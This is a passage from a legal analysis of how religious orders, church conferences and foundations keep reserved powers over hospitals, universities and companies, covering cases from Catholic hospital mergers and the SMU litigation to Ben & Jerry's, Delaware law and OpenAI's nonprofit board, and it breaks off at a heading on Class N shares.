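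State law can also stop a Catholic hospital from accepting a secular parent. In 2009 and 2010, Catholic Medical Center in Manchester, New Hampshire, and its Catholic parent company tried to join a system under Dartmouth-Hitchcock Health. The partners sorted medical procedures into three groups: those that doctors could perform at Catholic Medical Center; sterilisation and contraception, which they could provide only at Dartmouth offices that the Catholic hospital didn't lease; and abortion and in vitro fertilisation, which neither side's Manchester sites would offer. The partners admitted that nobody had tried such an arrangement under the Directives before, and the bishop gave only conditional approval.

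The attorney general objected in May 2010. According to *Report of the Director of Charitable Trusts Regarding the Proposed Acquisition Transaction* (DeLucia, 2010), the Catholic hospital would lose control over its core functions, and its directors' weakened duties would make it harder to carry out their charitable mission. Such a transfer of control needed a court's approval. The hospital's own leaders had agreed to the deal, so in this case a secular official did more than they did to protect the Catholic charity's independence.

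Another attempt at a deal with Dartmouth failed in May 2022. Valley News (2022) reported that this time Catholic Medical Center would have kept the final authority to remove a trustee and to hire or fire a chief executive. These powers were stronger than a veto over appointments, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms that satisfied state charity law and antitrust rules.

### A separately run unit for forbidden services

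Some partners move the forbidden services to a unit that the Catholic hospital doesn't control. In Troy, New York, the secular Samaritan Hospital became Catholic when it merged with St. Peter's Health System. The two sides turned part of Samaritan's second floor into the Burdett Care Center, a separate hospital with its own board, staff and finances. Burdett took over maternity care from Samaritan and a nearby Catholic hospital, and its doctors could perform sterilisations after a birth. The National Health Law Program calls such an arrangement a "hospital within a hospital".

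Sometimes little separates a Catholic hospital from the services it forbids. Singer and Lantz describe a Tennessee hospital in which only a sign, a logo, a driveway and a rent payment separated the sterilisation unit from the Catholic facility around it. In Austin, Texas, the Daughters of Charity's health network leased Brackenridge Hospital from the city, which insisted that contraception and sterilisation continue, but not abortion. The city paid for a family planning office on the fifth floor and its staff.

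The Vatican has rejected this solution at least once. In 1997 St. Peter's Medical Center in New Brunswick, New Jersey, wanted to merge with the secular Robert Wood Johnson hospital and move the services the Church forbids to an independent entity, with none of the revenue from them going to St. Peter's. The partners expected the merger to save more than $75 million over five years. A Vatican office refused permission because it thought separating the services on paper wouldn't protect the Church from scandal.

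Months later, the bishop of Providence, Rhode Island, read that decision about two other hospitals as a binding precedent and called off a merger between St. Joseph Health Services and Lifespan, a secular network. The talks had lasted about 18 months, the bishop had taken part in them, and the partners had used a structure they believed was acceptable. Singer and Lantz thought cases like this could make the Church look capricious.

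Directive 75 now prevents a Catholic partner from helping to create the unit. Cataldo argues that the Catholic side may still say what it cannot do, knowing that its partner will probably set up a separate entity. Carl Middleton, who was in charge of ethics at Catholic Health Initiatives, said his company left any such arrangement to the future partner, to complete before the deal. This makes the secular partner responsible for the unit's money, bylaws and staff, and the Catholic side can't help with them if they are left until after the merger.

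### A sale with covenants

A sponsor that sells its hospital can ask the buyer for covenants, such as a promise to keep following the Directives. The sponsor gives up its powers as a corporate member and relies on the contract. Gilden (2017), in *Exploring Legal Models to Preserve Catholicity*, found 41 Catholic hospitals in non-Catholic systems. Of these, 22 no longer had a Catholic sponsor and remained Catholic only through an agreement between the owner and the local bishop.

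Most of the agreements let the bishop appoint at least one director. In some, the board can't approve anything that affects Catholic identity without the vote of the bishop's appointee, which gives the bishop a veto. The owner usually has to employ a senior executive for mission or ethics and report regularly to the bishop. Some agreements require the hospital to maintain its level of charity care.

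If the two sides can't settle a dispute, the bishop can withdraw the hospital's Catholic identity. The owner then usually has to change the hospital's name and may have to return religious artefacts, but it keeps the hospital. Much the same penalty failed to change medical policy in Phoenix, so a sponsor that wants a stronger covenant needs to add one the owner would care about more, such as a large payment for a breach.

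Sellers sometimes accept the risk for a better price. In 1998 Saint Louis University, a Jesuit institution, sold its hospital to the for-profit chain Tenet for $100 million more than a group of Catholic systems had offered. Tenet promised to adopt the Directives, maintain charity care and put Jesuits on the hospital's governing board. The archbishop of St. Louis doubted that a for-profit company would stay faithful to the mission, and asked the Vatican to stop the sale. The Vatican decided that he had no authority to refuse the sale, because the university's board had held full control for more than 30 years. It did not rule on his doubt about for-profit ownership.

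Another sale to Tenet the same year showed how easily a board can remove a badly protected power. The bylaws of Queen of Angels-Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles required it to follow the Directives and made the local archbishop the final judge of whether it did. He decided that the sale would violate the Directives and ordered the board to stop. But the board could amend the bylaws without him, so it removed his right of approval. California's attorney general accepted that under state law he no longer had a say, required Tenet to maintain the hospital's past level of charity care, and let the sale proceed.

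### Catholic Medical Center and HCA

After its talks with Dartmouth failed, Catholic Medical Center had few alternatives. It lost $45.6 million in 2023 and $41.5 million in 2024, owed about $160 million and couldn't afford to replace a crumbling power plant. It looked for a Catholic buyer, as the Directives recommend, but found none that was both interested and rich enough. In June 2024 its board unanimously agreed to sell to HCA, which then owned 178 general hospitals, for $110 million. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Report of the Director of Charitable Trusts* (2025) sets out the terms.

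Before agreeing, a team from Manchester visited a Miami hospital that HCA had run under the Directives since buying it in 2011, and met the archbishop there. The visit seems to have reassured them. The hospital's record is some evidence that a for-profit owner can keep such a promise for more than a decade, but it may not be representative, because HCA was keen to show the hospital off.

HCA must sign an agreement with the bishop of Manchester and a new Catholic foundation. It has to run the hospital under the Directives, offer daily Mass, keep the crucifixes on display and send senior leaders for Catholic formation. The bishop can block changes to the mission statement and to the hospital's policy for following the Directives. The vice president in charge of mission also needs his approval. But he can only advise on the choice of chief executive, and the three trustees he nominates will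 sit on a board that only advises HCA.

So the bishop can stop HCA from rewriting the hospital's rules, but he can't replace the people who run it. If he decides that HCA has broken the agreement, he can end it. The hospital will then lose its Catholic identity, but control can't return to the seller.

The sponsor's side keeps the foundation, which will make grants for health care in the area. The bishop is its sole corporate member, with reserved powers, and approves its trustees. The foundation may not have much money, because the hospital's debts exceeded the sale price and the seller expected to rely heavily on collecting old bills to pay creditors and fund it. Rome and the bishop had both approved the sale by 6 December 2024. New Hampshire's attorney general then approved it, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Attorney General approves Catholic Medical Center partnership with HCA Healthcare*.

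### Conditions set by attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, and in some states they review the sale or merger of a nonprofit hospital. California's attorney general must approve such deals and can attach conditions. New Hampshire's has up to 180 days to decide whether a hospital's board chose its buyer with care and whether the deal serves the community.

In the HCA sale, the New Hampshire office worried that HCA's promises were weak. HCA had agreed to keep a list of core services, including maternity care, for ten years, but the contract contained several exceptions. For example, HCA could close a service if patient numbers fell below two-thirds of the earlier average, or if the service lost money for 12 months in a row after the first year. If HCA broke the promise, the foundation could take the matter only to an accounting firm or to arbitration.

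The office had recent reason for concern, because HCA had bought Frisbie Memorial Hospital in Rochester, New Hampshire, in 2020 and ended its maternity service in 2022. The dispute over the closure ended in a settlement that provided $750,000 to a local health foundation and released restrictions on another $2 million, but did not reopen the maternity service. In late 2023 North Carolina sued HCA, alleging that it had failed to maintain emergency and cancer services after another purchase. HCA disputes the allegation.

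New Hampshire therefore negotiated more mental health services and a firmer ten-year commitment to maternity care in Manchester, with fewer exceptions. It also won the right to enforce HCA's promises on core services and its pledge to invest $200 million in the hospital over ten years. The state's Department of Justice can enforce these commitments without the limits that bind the foundation, so the promises about services have a stronger enforcer than the promise to follow the Directives.

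In California, by contrast, the state's conditions can work against the Church's rules. In 2018, when the attorney general approved the merger that created CommonSpirit, the conditions protected reproductive services, charity care and contracts with public insurance programmes, and required regular compliance reports. They applied only in California, though the system operated in 21 states. Patients at CommonSpirit's non-Catholic hospitals in other states had to rely on whatever the company and the bishops had agreed.

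### Complaints from both sides

Patients' advocates say that the secular partner loses services. The National Health Law Program says the 2018 revision of the Directives requires "all mergers" to follow them in full. That claim is broader than Directive 74, which covers whatever the Catholic institution controls, but the fear of losing services is reasonable where the Catholic partner takes control.

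In one of the four cases KFF studied, the public hospital in a joint venture gave up abortion, though it had rarely performed any and nearby clinics offered them. In another, a Catholic and a Protestant hospital formed a nonsectarian medical centre. An earlier attempt had collapsed over abortion, so this time they left the question to the new board, which voted to end abortions except to save a woman's life. Postponing the decision made the merger easier, but residents couldn't know beforehand what they would lose.

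The public hospital and the academic medical centre both continued to offer sterilisation, as did Brackenridge. Sponsors in these deals refused to accept elective abortion but often accepted sterilisation, although Directive 70 forbids immediate cooperation in either. Four case studies and a few reported deals are too few to show how common this is.

Some Catholics complain that sponsors concede far too much. The Lepanto Institute, a group that investigates Catholic organisations, claims that CommonSpirit has blurred the difference between its Catholic and non-Catholic hospitals "to the point of obscurity". The institute found that employee health plans at 14 of the Catholic hospitals covered gender-related drugs and procedures. Catholic Relief Services and the Archdiocese of Philadelphia have both disputed the institute's earlier work, Catholic News Agency reports. Covering a procedure for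 employees is also different from performing it at the hospital. Mercy San Juan, one of CommonSpirit's Catholic hospitals in California, faced a lawsuit for refusing to perform a hysterectomy on a transgender man.

However, the complaint about uneven enforcement also has support from the opposite side. According to the National Health Law Program, some Catholic hospitals quietly provide forbidden services case by case, and one in Gilroy, California, allowed a very small number of sterilisations if the doctor applied directly to the archdiocese. If a merger relies on such tolerance, the secular partner could lose it when a new bishop arrives, and the sponsor can't honestly tell its partner what the rules are.

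This is what each side kept, or was promised, in the main cases:

| Deal | Sponsor's control and Catholic rules | Services and public commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty and Bon Secours, 1997 | Hospital became Catholic | Only what the Directives allow |
| Public hospital joint venture (KFF) | Equal board; ban on direct abortion and assisted suicide | Contraception and sterilisation continued |
| Academic medical centre merger (KFF) | Directives on the Catholic campus; equal say in the system | Medical centre kept its services, including abortions for medical reasons |
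| Catholic Medical Center and Dartmouth, 2010 | Hospital stayed independent after the state objected | No merger, so no change |
| Dignity Health, later CommonSpirit | Directives at Catholic hospitals | California protected services at non-Catholic hospitals |
| Samaritan and St. Peter's, Troy | Hospital became Catholic, apart from the Burdett unit | Maternity care and sterilisation in the Burdett unit |
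| Saint Louis University Hospital and Tenet, 1998 | Promise to follow the Directives; Jesuits on the board | Promise to maintain charity care |
| Queen of Angels-Hollywood Presbyterian and Tenet, 1998 | Archbishop lost his approval right | State required past level of charity care |
| Catholic Medical Center and HCA, approved 2025 | Promise to follow the Directives; bishop can block some changes or withdraw Catholic identity | Ten-year promises on core services and investment, which the state can enforce |

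## Enforcing reserved powers when the subsidiary or partner resists

New Hampshire can sue HCA if the company breaks its promises on core services. A religious order or foundation usually has to enforce its own powers, and a board willing to ignore the sponsor's veto may also deny that the sponsor has any right to sue.

Suppose Lakeside's board signs the $12 million sale of its clinic without asking the order, whose approval it needs. The order could refuse consent and tell the buyer. A careful buyer or lender won't hand over money without proof of every required approval, so a refusal can stop a sale without a lawsuit. A refusal does much less when the board can act without anyone else's cooperation, for example by letting surgeons start performing a forbidden operation.

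As sole corporate member, the order could also replace the directors, though that wouldn't undo a completed sale. If the governing documents allow removal only for cause, the removed directors can dispute whether there was cause.

If the order sued, it would probably ask for an injunction to forbid the sale or a declaration that the sale needed its approval. Damages are less useful, since an ignored veto may not have cost the order any money. The law also limits who can sue. In Texas, only a corporation's members or shareholders, the corporation itself and the state attorney general can challenge an act because it exceeds the limits in the corporation's charter, as Justice Lehrmann explains in *Southern Methodist University v. South Central Jurisdictional Conference* (2025). A corporate member like Lakeside's order would qualify, but a bishop or foundation that the charter merely names might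 not. To enforce a contract, someone generally has to be a party to it or a person the parties intended to have that right.

The order could instead ask the attorney general to act. But attorneys general choose their own cases and may have quite different aims from the mission body. A bishop can also withdraw a hospital's Catholic name, though doing so changed little in Phoenix.

### Southern Methodist University

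A predecessor of the United Methodist Church founded Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas in 1911. From 1916 the university's charter prohibited amendments that the church hadn't approved. Under the 1996 version, SMU was "to be forever owned, maintained and controlled by" the South Central Jurisdictional Conference, a regional body of the church. The Conference elected the trustees and could remove them for cause. SMU needed its consent to sell or lease campus property, and the charter provided that no amendment "shall ever be made" without its approval. This wording clearly let the Conference block amendments, but SMU had no corporate members, so the Conference wasn't one.

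In 2019 the national church tightened enforcement of its bans on gay clergy and same-sex marriage. That November SMU's trustees voted 34 to 1 to remove all the Conference's powers and every reference to it from the articles. *Statement from President Turner regarding our relationship with the United Methodist Church* described the board as "the ultimate authority for the University".

The Conference had elected the trustees who voted to remove it, so its power to choose them hadn't protected it. The only trustee to vote against the change, Bishop Scott Jones, later joined the Conference's lawsuit. The board ended his membership, and the courts dismissed his claims.

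SMU then filed the new articles with the Texas secretary of state. It disclosed on the form that the church hadn't approved them and said that Texas law neither required nor permitted such approval. The secretary of state accepted them anyway. The Conference later claimed that SMU had filed a false document, but lost on this point because SMU had disclosed the missing approval.

The larger dispute was over whether the Conference could sue at all. SMU argued that in a nonprofit with no members, a majority of the board can amend the articles. It also argued that the Conference had no right to sue, even if the board had broken the articles, because it wasn't a member, a shareholder, the corporation or the attorney general. The Conference replied that the 1996 articles were still in force and that SMU had also broken a contract. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2021, an appeals court revived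 most of it in 2023, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled on 27 June 2025.

The court let the Conference go ahead, mainly because of section 22.207 of the state's Business Organizations Code, which lets a church conference elect and control the board of a charitable or educational corporation. Lehrmann reasoned that the legislature wouldn't have granted this right without a means of enforcing it. The attorney general couldn't have enforced it instead, because the relevant law lets that office stop an unauthorised act but not undo one that has taken effect.

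On the contract claim, the court agreed with SMU that the articles weren't a contract between the university and the Conference. But articles of incorporation are a contract of sorts between a corporation and the state, and the court took the unusual step of holding that the Conference could sue as a third-party beneficiary of that contract. A third-party beneficiary is someone the parties intended both to benefit from the contract and to be able to enforce it.

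Justice Bland, dissenting in part, thought this went too far because Texas has to accept any articles that comply with the law, so it can hardly have intended to benefit the Conference by accepting these. Bland would have let the Conference seek a declaration of its rights but not damages, and pointed out that the Texas constitution gives the attorney general the job of policing corporate charters. The objection to the majority's theory seems fair, but accepting it would have done the Conference little harm, because the Conference mainly wanted its veto back.

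The ruling settled only that the Conference could ask for its veto to be restored. The two sides reached an agreement before any court decided whether the 2019 articles were valid. On 18 March 2026 they announced that SMU had filed new articles and that they would dismiss the case. According to UM News' *Church, SMU resolve legal dispute*, the new articles preserve the university's relationship with the Conference. But neither that report nor the *Joint Statement from the South Central Jurisdiction of The United Methodist Church* (2026) mentions whether the Conference can still block amendments.

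The dispute had lasted more than six years. In 2024, the national church had dropped the bans that started it, but the lawsuit had continued.

A similar case is now before a court in Dallas. Highland Park United Methodist Church changed its governing documents in 2022, and its regional conference has sued. In a September 2026 filing, the congregation's leaders said they wanted to keep the church "legally insulated" from the denomination's disputes (Wingfield, 2026, *HPUMC sought to be 'legally insulated' from UMC strife*).

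Courts in other states might rule differently. Lehrmann cites a 2009 Missouri case in which a Baptist convention had a role in electing a conference centre's trustees but wasn't a member of the corporation. The court held that nonmembers get no contract rights from a corporation's articles alone. It suggested that the convention could have protected itself with a clause requiring its approval for amendments. SMU's articles had such a clause, but the Conference still had to litigate for years to establish that it could sue over it.

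### Why courts avoid religious doctrine

The judges in the SMU case didn't have to decide whether the church was right about same-sex marriage, or whether SMU was still Methodist enough. The First Amendment bars courts from ruling on theology, church discipline or the internal government of a church. In a 1976 case about the Serbian Orthodox Church, the US Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review whether the church's highest tribunal had followed the church's constitution.

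Courts can still decide who owns a building or who may amend a corporation's articles. They apply the same property, trust, contract and corporate law to a church as to anyone else, an approach lawyers call "neutral principles". On religious questions they defer to the proper church authority. Justice Young, concurring in the SMU case, warned that a judge who settled a doctrinal dispute to help a church would undermine the independence the judge meant to protect.

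Dismissing a case because it is religious can leave a church worse off. Becket, a religious liberty group, argued that the Constitution required the court to enforce the Conference's control of SMU. First Liberty Institute, another such group, thought the dispute was religious and the court had to dismiss it. Dismissal would have left SMU's board in charge under the new articles. Lehrmann accepted that a court would have to dismiss a case it couldn't decide without answering a religious question.

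A sponsor therefore has to write powers that a judge can enforce without ruling on theology. Suppose Lakeside's surgeons remove a woman's fallopian tubes, and the hospital insists that the operation treated a disease and so complied with the Directives. A judge probably couldn't decide whether Catholic teaching allowed the operation. But if the bylaws make the bishop's written decision final, the judge only has to find out what the bishop decided and whether the bylaws were still in force. The archbishop of Los Angeles had a clause like this at Queen of Angels until the board deleted it.

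### Christ Hospital and the Health Alliance

Judge Winkler's 2008 opinion in an Ohio case, *Health Alliance of Greater Cincinnati v. Christ Hosp*, shows how a court can handle a broad mission clause. In 1995 Christ Hospital and the University of Cincinnati created the Health Alliance of Greater Cincinnati to manage several hospitals as one system. The hospitals handed over their revenue and most of their management but reserved some powers against the Alliance.

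Each hospital kept its property and "ultimate responsibility" for its charitable mission. It could monitor the Alliance, and it had to approve any sale of its major assets or change in the Alliance's mission. It could also "declare an event of default". The Alliance had to run the system consistently with each hospital's charitable mission. If the Alliance failed to do so and didn't start fixing the problem within 30 days of a written notice, the hospital could leave.

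In 2005 the Alliance asked the hospitals to give up many of these powers, including the power to leave. Christ Hospital and another member, St. Luke, refused. Then the Alliance's chief executive made remarks that led Christ Hospital's directors to believe he wanted to close its main site. The directors set up a task force and hired Accenture, which found that the hospital produced nearly 40 per cent of the Alliance's operating income and that the Alliance was investing too little in it.

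Christ gave notice in January 2006 that it was leaving, citing a disagreement over payments and undelivered certificates. The trial judge later found that these weren't valid grounds for leaving. In March Christ sent a second notice, which accused the Alliance of preventing the hospital from carrying out its charitable mission. The judge agreed that Christ could leave on those grounds.

On appeal, the Alliance argued that Christ had to prove an actual default, and that nobody had shown it couldn't fulfil its mission. The appeals court held that the agreement gave Christ's board the authority to decide whether the Alliance had defaulted, so it asked only whether the board had decided in good faith. The court concluded that the board had, based on the task force, the Accenture reports, the views of medical staff and advice from lawyers.

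The appeals court also held that the Alliance owed the hospitals a fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty and good faith beyond the terms of the contract) because they had trusted it with their money and management. The Alliance had broken that duty in several ways, such as paying for the lawsuit with the hospitals' revenue while refusing to let Christ and St. Luke use their own revenue for lawyers. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Fiduciary Duties Within Hospital Systems* (2008) notes that, oddly, the trial court's decision let St. Luke leave even though the Alliance hadn't defaulted on its duty to St. Luke's mission. The agreement let any member leave after an uncured default towards another member.

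Christ's veto over debt worked less well. The Alliance wanted the hospitals to back $220 million of borrowing for a new hospital in West Chester, Ohio. The loan documents required certificates showing that every hospital consented, and Christ got a temporary court order barring the Alliance from committing Christ to the debt without its consent. Christ stayed out of the debt but didn't stop the project, because the Alliance paid cash for the new hospital instead.

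After Christ and St. Luke left, the system broke up. A 2010 accord made the University of Cincinnati the Alliance's only remaining member, according to the university's *UC, Jewish Health System Inc. and Fort Hamilton Hospital Reach Accord* (2010).

### Hoag and Providence

Hoag Memorial Hospital Presbyterian, in Orange County, California, also wanted to leave a larger system, but its case ended before a court decided whether it had the right to. Hoag affiliated with the Catholic system St. Joseph Health in 2012, and the two created a new body with a seven-member board to integrate them. In 2016 the much larger Providence absorbed St. Joseph, and Hoag came with it.

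In May 2020 Hoag sued to end the affiliation, complaining that it was a "captive affiliate", according to KFF Health News' *Orange County Hospital Seeks Divorce From Large Catholic Health System*. Its complaint said that restrictions in the Catholic system had compromised "Presbyterian beliefs, values and policies". According to a Los Angeles Times column, *Sick of religious limits on care, a hospital seeks to end partnership* (2020), the Catholic partners had banned Hoag's doctors from performing abortions after promising that the deal wouldn't affect their work.

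In *Hoag Affiliation with Providence St. Joseph Health*, Providence's regional chief executive, Wexler, gave a different account. Wexler said that St. Joseph took Hoag in when Hoag was struggling after its largest physician network left, and that St. Joseph wanted to strengthen health care across the county.

Providence asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiff, the Association of Presbyterian Members of Hoag, had no right to bring it. According to Hoag, Judge David Hoffer refused to dismiss the complaint on that ground. His decision let the case continue but did not establish that Hoag could leave Providence.

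While Hoag remained in Providence's system during the lawsuit, Providence removed Hoag's three facilities from a list on its website and dropped Hoag's specialists from one of its managed care networks. Hoag regarded this as retaliation, according to another column, the Los Angeles Times' *A top California hospital says it's the target of retaliation* (2021). A mission body that sues its partner should expect to keep depending on that partner for months or years.

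The two sides settled, and the affiliation ended by 31 January 2022. The settlement terms are confidential, so we can't tell what Hoag gave up. California's attorney general had to approve the split. According to Healthcare Finance News, the order approving it listed Hoag's commitments to provide abortions in its own facilities, start a formal family planning programme and recruit specialists. Hoag probably welcomed most of this. A Catholic sponsor trying to leave a secular system might have faced similar requests.

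No judge decided whether Providence had compromised Presbyterian beliefs. If the case had gone to trial, the court would probably have looked for an answer in the contracts and corporate documents, for the same reason as in Texas.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tried to protect a secular mission inside a commercial group. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with authority over the brand's integrity and social mission. The founders had insisted on explicit wording, according to a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2022). Ben & Jerry's had announced that it would stop doing business in the occupied West Bank, and it brought the suit to stop Unilever from selling the rights to its brand to an Israeli businessman.

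In another lawsuit, begun in 2024 and still going on, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's accuse Unilever of forcing out the company's chief executive and blocking its political statements. Unilever says it acted within its contractual rights. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's and has inherited the dispute.

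Section 6.14 of the merger agreement bars the parent from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing, relies on this clause. The parent instead used new nine-year term limits, applied retroactively, to force out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had left by late January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

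ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports that Magnum says the directors became "ineligible" and that its contract allowed what it did. The directors say Magnum breached the merger agreement. A sponsor drafting a similar clause could avoid this argument by controlling term limits and eligibility rules as well as removal.

The independent directors then lost much of their case because neither they nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation had the right to sue on behalf of the ice cream company, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. Disputes over payments and board governance can go ahead, so the directors may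 still win something.

The merger agreement had given the independent board a mission to protect, but not the right to go to court in the company's name. Another weakness is that the foundation depends on the ice cream business for its funding, which the plaintiffs accuse Unilever of trying to cut off, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Christ Hospital had a similar problem when the Alliance controlled its revenue. A mission body that may have to sue its own company needs money that the company can't withhold.

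### Delaware and the Moelis agreement

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute leaves management to the board unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A veto in an ordinary contract isn't in the certificate, so it can conflict with this rule.

One day before its shares began trading publicly in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action, according to Case Briefs Co's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, arguing that the agreement took away decisions that section 141(a) gives to the board.

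In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, ruled that most of the challenged terms were invalid. The agreement concerned governance itself and took away much of the directors' freedom to decide, whereas an agreement about selling goods can legally limit a board's choices. According to Pierson Ferdinand, Laster said the founder could have had most of the same control through the certificate or through a "golden share", a special class of share.

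Company lawyers objected strongly because such agreements had become common. Within six months the legislature had added section 122(18) to the corporation statute. It lets a company make governance agreements with its stockholders "notwithstanding § 141(a)", as quoted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024). The company can promise to act or not act in specified ways. But the contract can contain only terms that the certificate of incorporation could have contained, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It*.

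The new section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers older agreements, except in lawsuits that were already under way, so the old law still governed the Moelis case. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. It didn't decide whether the terms were valid, and it didn't interpret the new section, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

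A mission body that holds stock can therefore now put a veto in a contract with much more confidence. One that holds no stock can't rely on section 122(18), and the appeal didn't give a clear answer about the older rule. Courts are still working out which contracts the section covers. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery treated a chief executive's employment agreement as a stockholder agreement (*Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement*, 2026).

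### Charter, bylaws, share or contract

These disputes suggest different risks for each place where a mission body might write its powers:

| Place | Who might take the power away | Who can enforce it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Whoever can amend it | Members or stockholders; others only if the law allows | The board files an amendment anyway, as at SMU |
| Bylaws | Often the board alone | Usually the same people as for the charter | The board deletes the power, as at Queen of Angels |
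| Special-class share | Whoever can amend the charter terms that create it | The holder, as a stockholder | The directors it elects may disagree with it |
| Contract | Normally only the parties, by agreement | The parties, and anyone they meant to be able to sue | The right people can't sue, as at Ben & Jerry's |

The charter is the best place for the main powers, including a veto over changes to the charter. It is public, so buyers and lenders can find it, and it satisfies section 141(a). A special-class share also makes its holder a stockholder, whereas SMU's Conference was only an outsider named in the charter.

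Contracts work well for detailed promises, such as a duty to hand over reports or pay the mission body's legal costs. They can also bind people outside the company. In Cincinnati, for example, the loan documents did this by requiring certificates of consent. Bylaws are best kept for procedures.

### When the mission isn't religious

Section 22.207 helped the Methodists, but it covers bodies made up of representatives from churches or other religious associations, so a secular foundation couldn't use it. Lehrmann left open whether SMU's argument would succeed against anyone else, and Young thought the argument would be compelling without that section. A secular foundation might therefore be unable to enforce the same veto in a Texas nonprofit's charter. It would be much safer as a corporate member or, in a business, as a stockholder.

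The First Amendment limits how courts can rule on religious questions, but it doesn't stop a judge from interpreting a secular standard. Suppose a foundation can block the release of any AI model that is "unreasonably dangerous", and the company releases one over its objection. A court could hear from engineers and decide whether the model met that description. The foundation might not like this, because a judge with no background in AI would be making the foundation's decision, probably after hearing more experts from the company's side.

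A better wording, based on Christ Hospital's agreement, would let the foundation block any model that it "determines in good faith" to be unreasonably dangerous. A judge would then examine how the foundation reached its decision, and could uphold it without agreeing with it. The Constitution gives churches similar deference on doctrine, but a secular body has to write it into its documents. The foundation would also have to keep records of the evidence and advice it considered. The Ohio ruling came from one state appeals court and depended on a particular agreement, so a Delaware judge wouldn't have to follow it.

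In a case about the lender MPower Financing, the Delaware Court of Chancery exempted directors of public benefit corporations from the usual duty to get stockholders the best price when selling control, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). This gives directors more freedom to protect the company's mission, but it doesn't let an outside foundation force them to. A public official can help with enforcement. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement with California's attorney general, but a foundation can't choose that official's priorities.

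Lawsuits are also slow. Hoag needed about 20 months to leave Providence, and Christ Hospital waited more than two and a half years for its appeal ruling. A company can release a product in a day. A foundation could ask for a temporary court order like the one Christ Hospital obtained, but a clause barring the company from going ahead until the dispute is settled would protect it better. The Cincinnati agreement had a weaker version, which required 60 days' notice before anyone sued. The Alliance went to court after 29 days, and the judges counted that against it.

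## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls its commercial company

A majority of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board could once dismiss the chief executive of the whole enterprise without a lawsuit, a notice period or anyone else's consent. The nonprofit dates from 2015, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the board controlled both. The directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and within five days they had agreed to take him back.

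### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership, but gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and Brockman resigned the same day.

The pressure to reverse Altman's dismissal came from people who had no vote on it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Other investors considered suing. Then Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,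 who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter.

Altman returned as chief executive. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor became its new chair.

Nobody had found a flaw in the governing documents, and the directors could have stood by their decision. But the staff might then have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power over them. A religious order that dismisses a hospital's chief executive rarely has this problem, because the building and most of the nurses stay. An AI developer's staff can leave within a week, so a mission body needs them to see its decisions as at least reasonable. OpenAI's directors made that harder by explaining so little about their decision.

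Some critics think the nonprofit's control never recovered. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### How the nonprofit stayed in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a grant-making charity with no more say than any other minority shareholder.

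The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She began a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose agreement with its founder was then before the Delaware courts.

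OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" and become a large shareholder in the new company. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC.

Both states agreed not to object to the deal in return for largely matching commitments, but neither formally approved it. OpenAI's commitments to California are in a memorandum of understanding between the company and the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta said at the time that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

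### Class N shares and six vetoes

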